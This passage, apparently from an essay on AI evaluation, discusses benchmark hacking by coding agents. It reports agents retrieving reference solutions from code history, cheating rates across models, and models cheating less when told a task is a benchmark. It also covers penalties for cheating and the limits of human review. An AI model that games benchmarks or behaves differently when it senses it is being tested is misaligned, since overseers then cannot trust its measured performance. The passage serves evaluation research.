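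Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a less successful fix. The company, which trains coding models, found that its agent was retrieving reference solutions from the history of the code it was working on. Removing the history was easy, but when the company read more of the agent's work, it found other tricks, some of which no change to the benchmark could prevent.

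Rule checks also need a suitable penalty. In PostTrainBench, an agent caught cheating gets the base model's score. Gao and colleagues note that an honest model that turns out worse than the base model gets that score too. An agent whose honest attempts have failed therefore won't lower its score by cheating, even if it is caught. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of *Steering RL Training*, penalising detected cheating worked better than screening it out. With an inaccurate detector, however, penalties damaged the model's coding ability more than screening did, presumably because they also punished honest work.

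The newest models may need less policing, but a low rate of cheating in a test may not mean a low rate elsewhere. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports tests by the safety company Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of attempts. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this quick experiment on a single task very tentative. If the effect is general, a measured rate of cheating is also a proxy, because models cheat less when they can tell they are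 being tested.

### Human review

People can notice problems that no rule covers, as Poolside's staff did, but they also make mistakes. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes how three experts reviewed each of 1,699 software problems and kept 500 for the benchmark. A later audit still found tests that rejected correct solutions.

Zheng and colleagues had people check 400 of RSI-Prime's decision records, and the reviewers accepted 97.5% of the quality assessments. However, the reviewers saw the model's verdict and its reasons before giving their own opinion, which probably encouraged them to agree. Since 92% of decisions had a favourable verdict, a random sample of 400 would also include only about 30 unfavourable ones, too few to show much about how well the model recognises bad decisions. A better check would hide the verdicts and include many more of the decisions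 the model had rejected.

Reviewers can't read everything in RSI-Prime, because there are 350 runs and the agents themselves write about 127,000 tokens in each, roughly the length of a novel. Reviewers could concentrate on the runs with unusually large improvements, where successful cheating is most likely, and read a random sample of the others. A single search needs much less review, because only the winning run has to be free of cheating.
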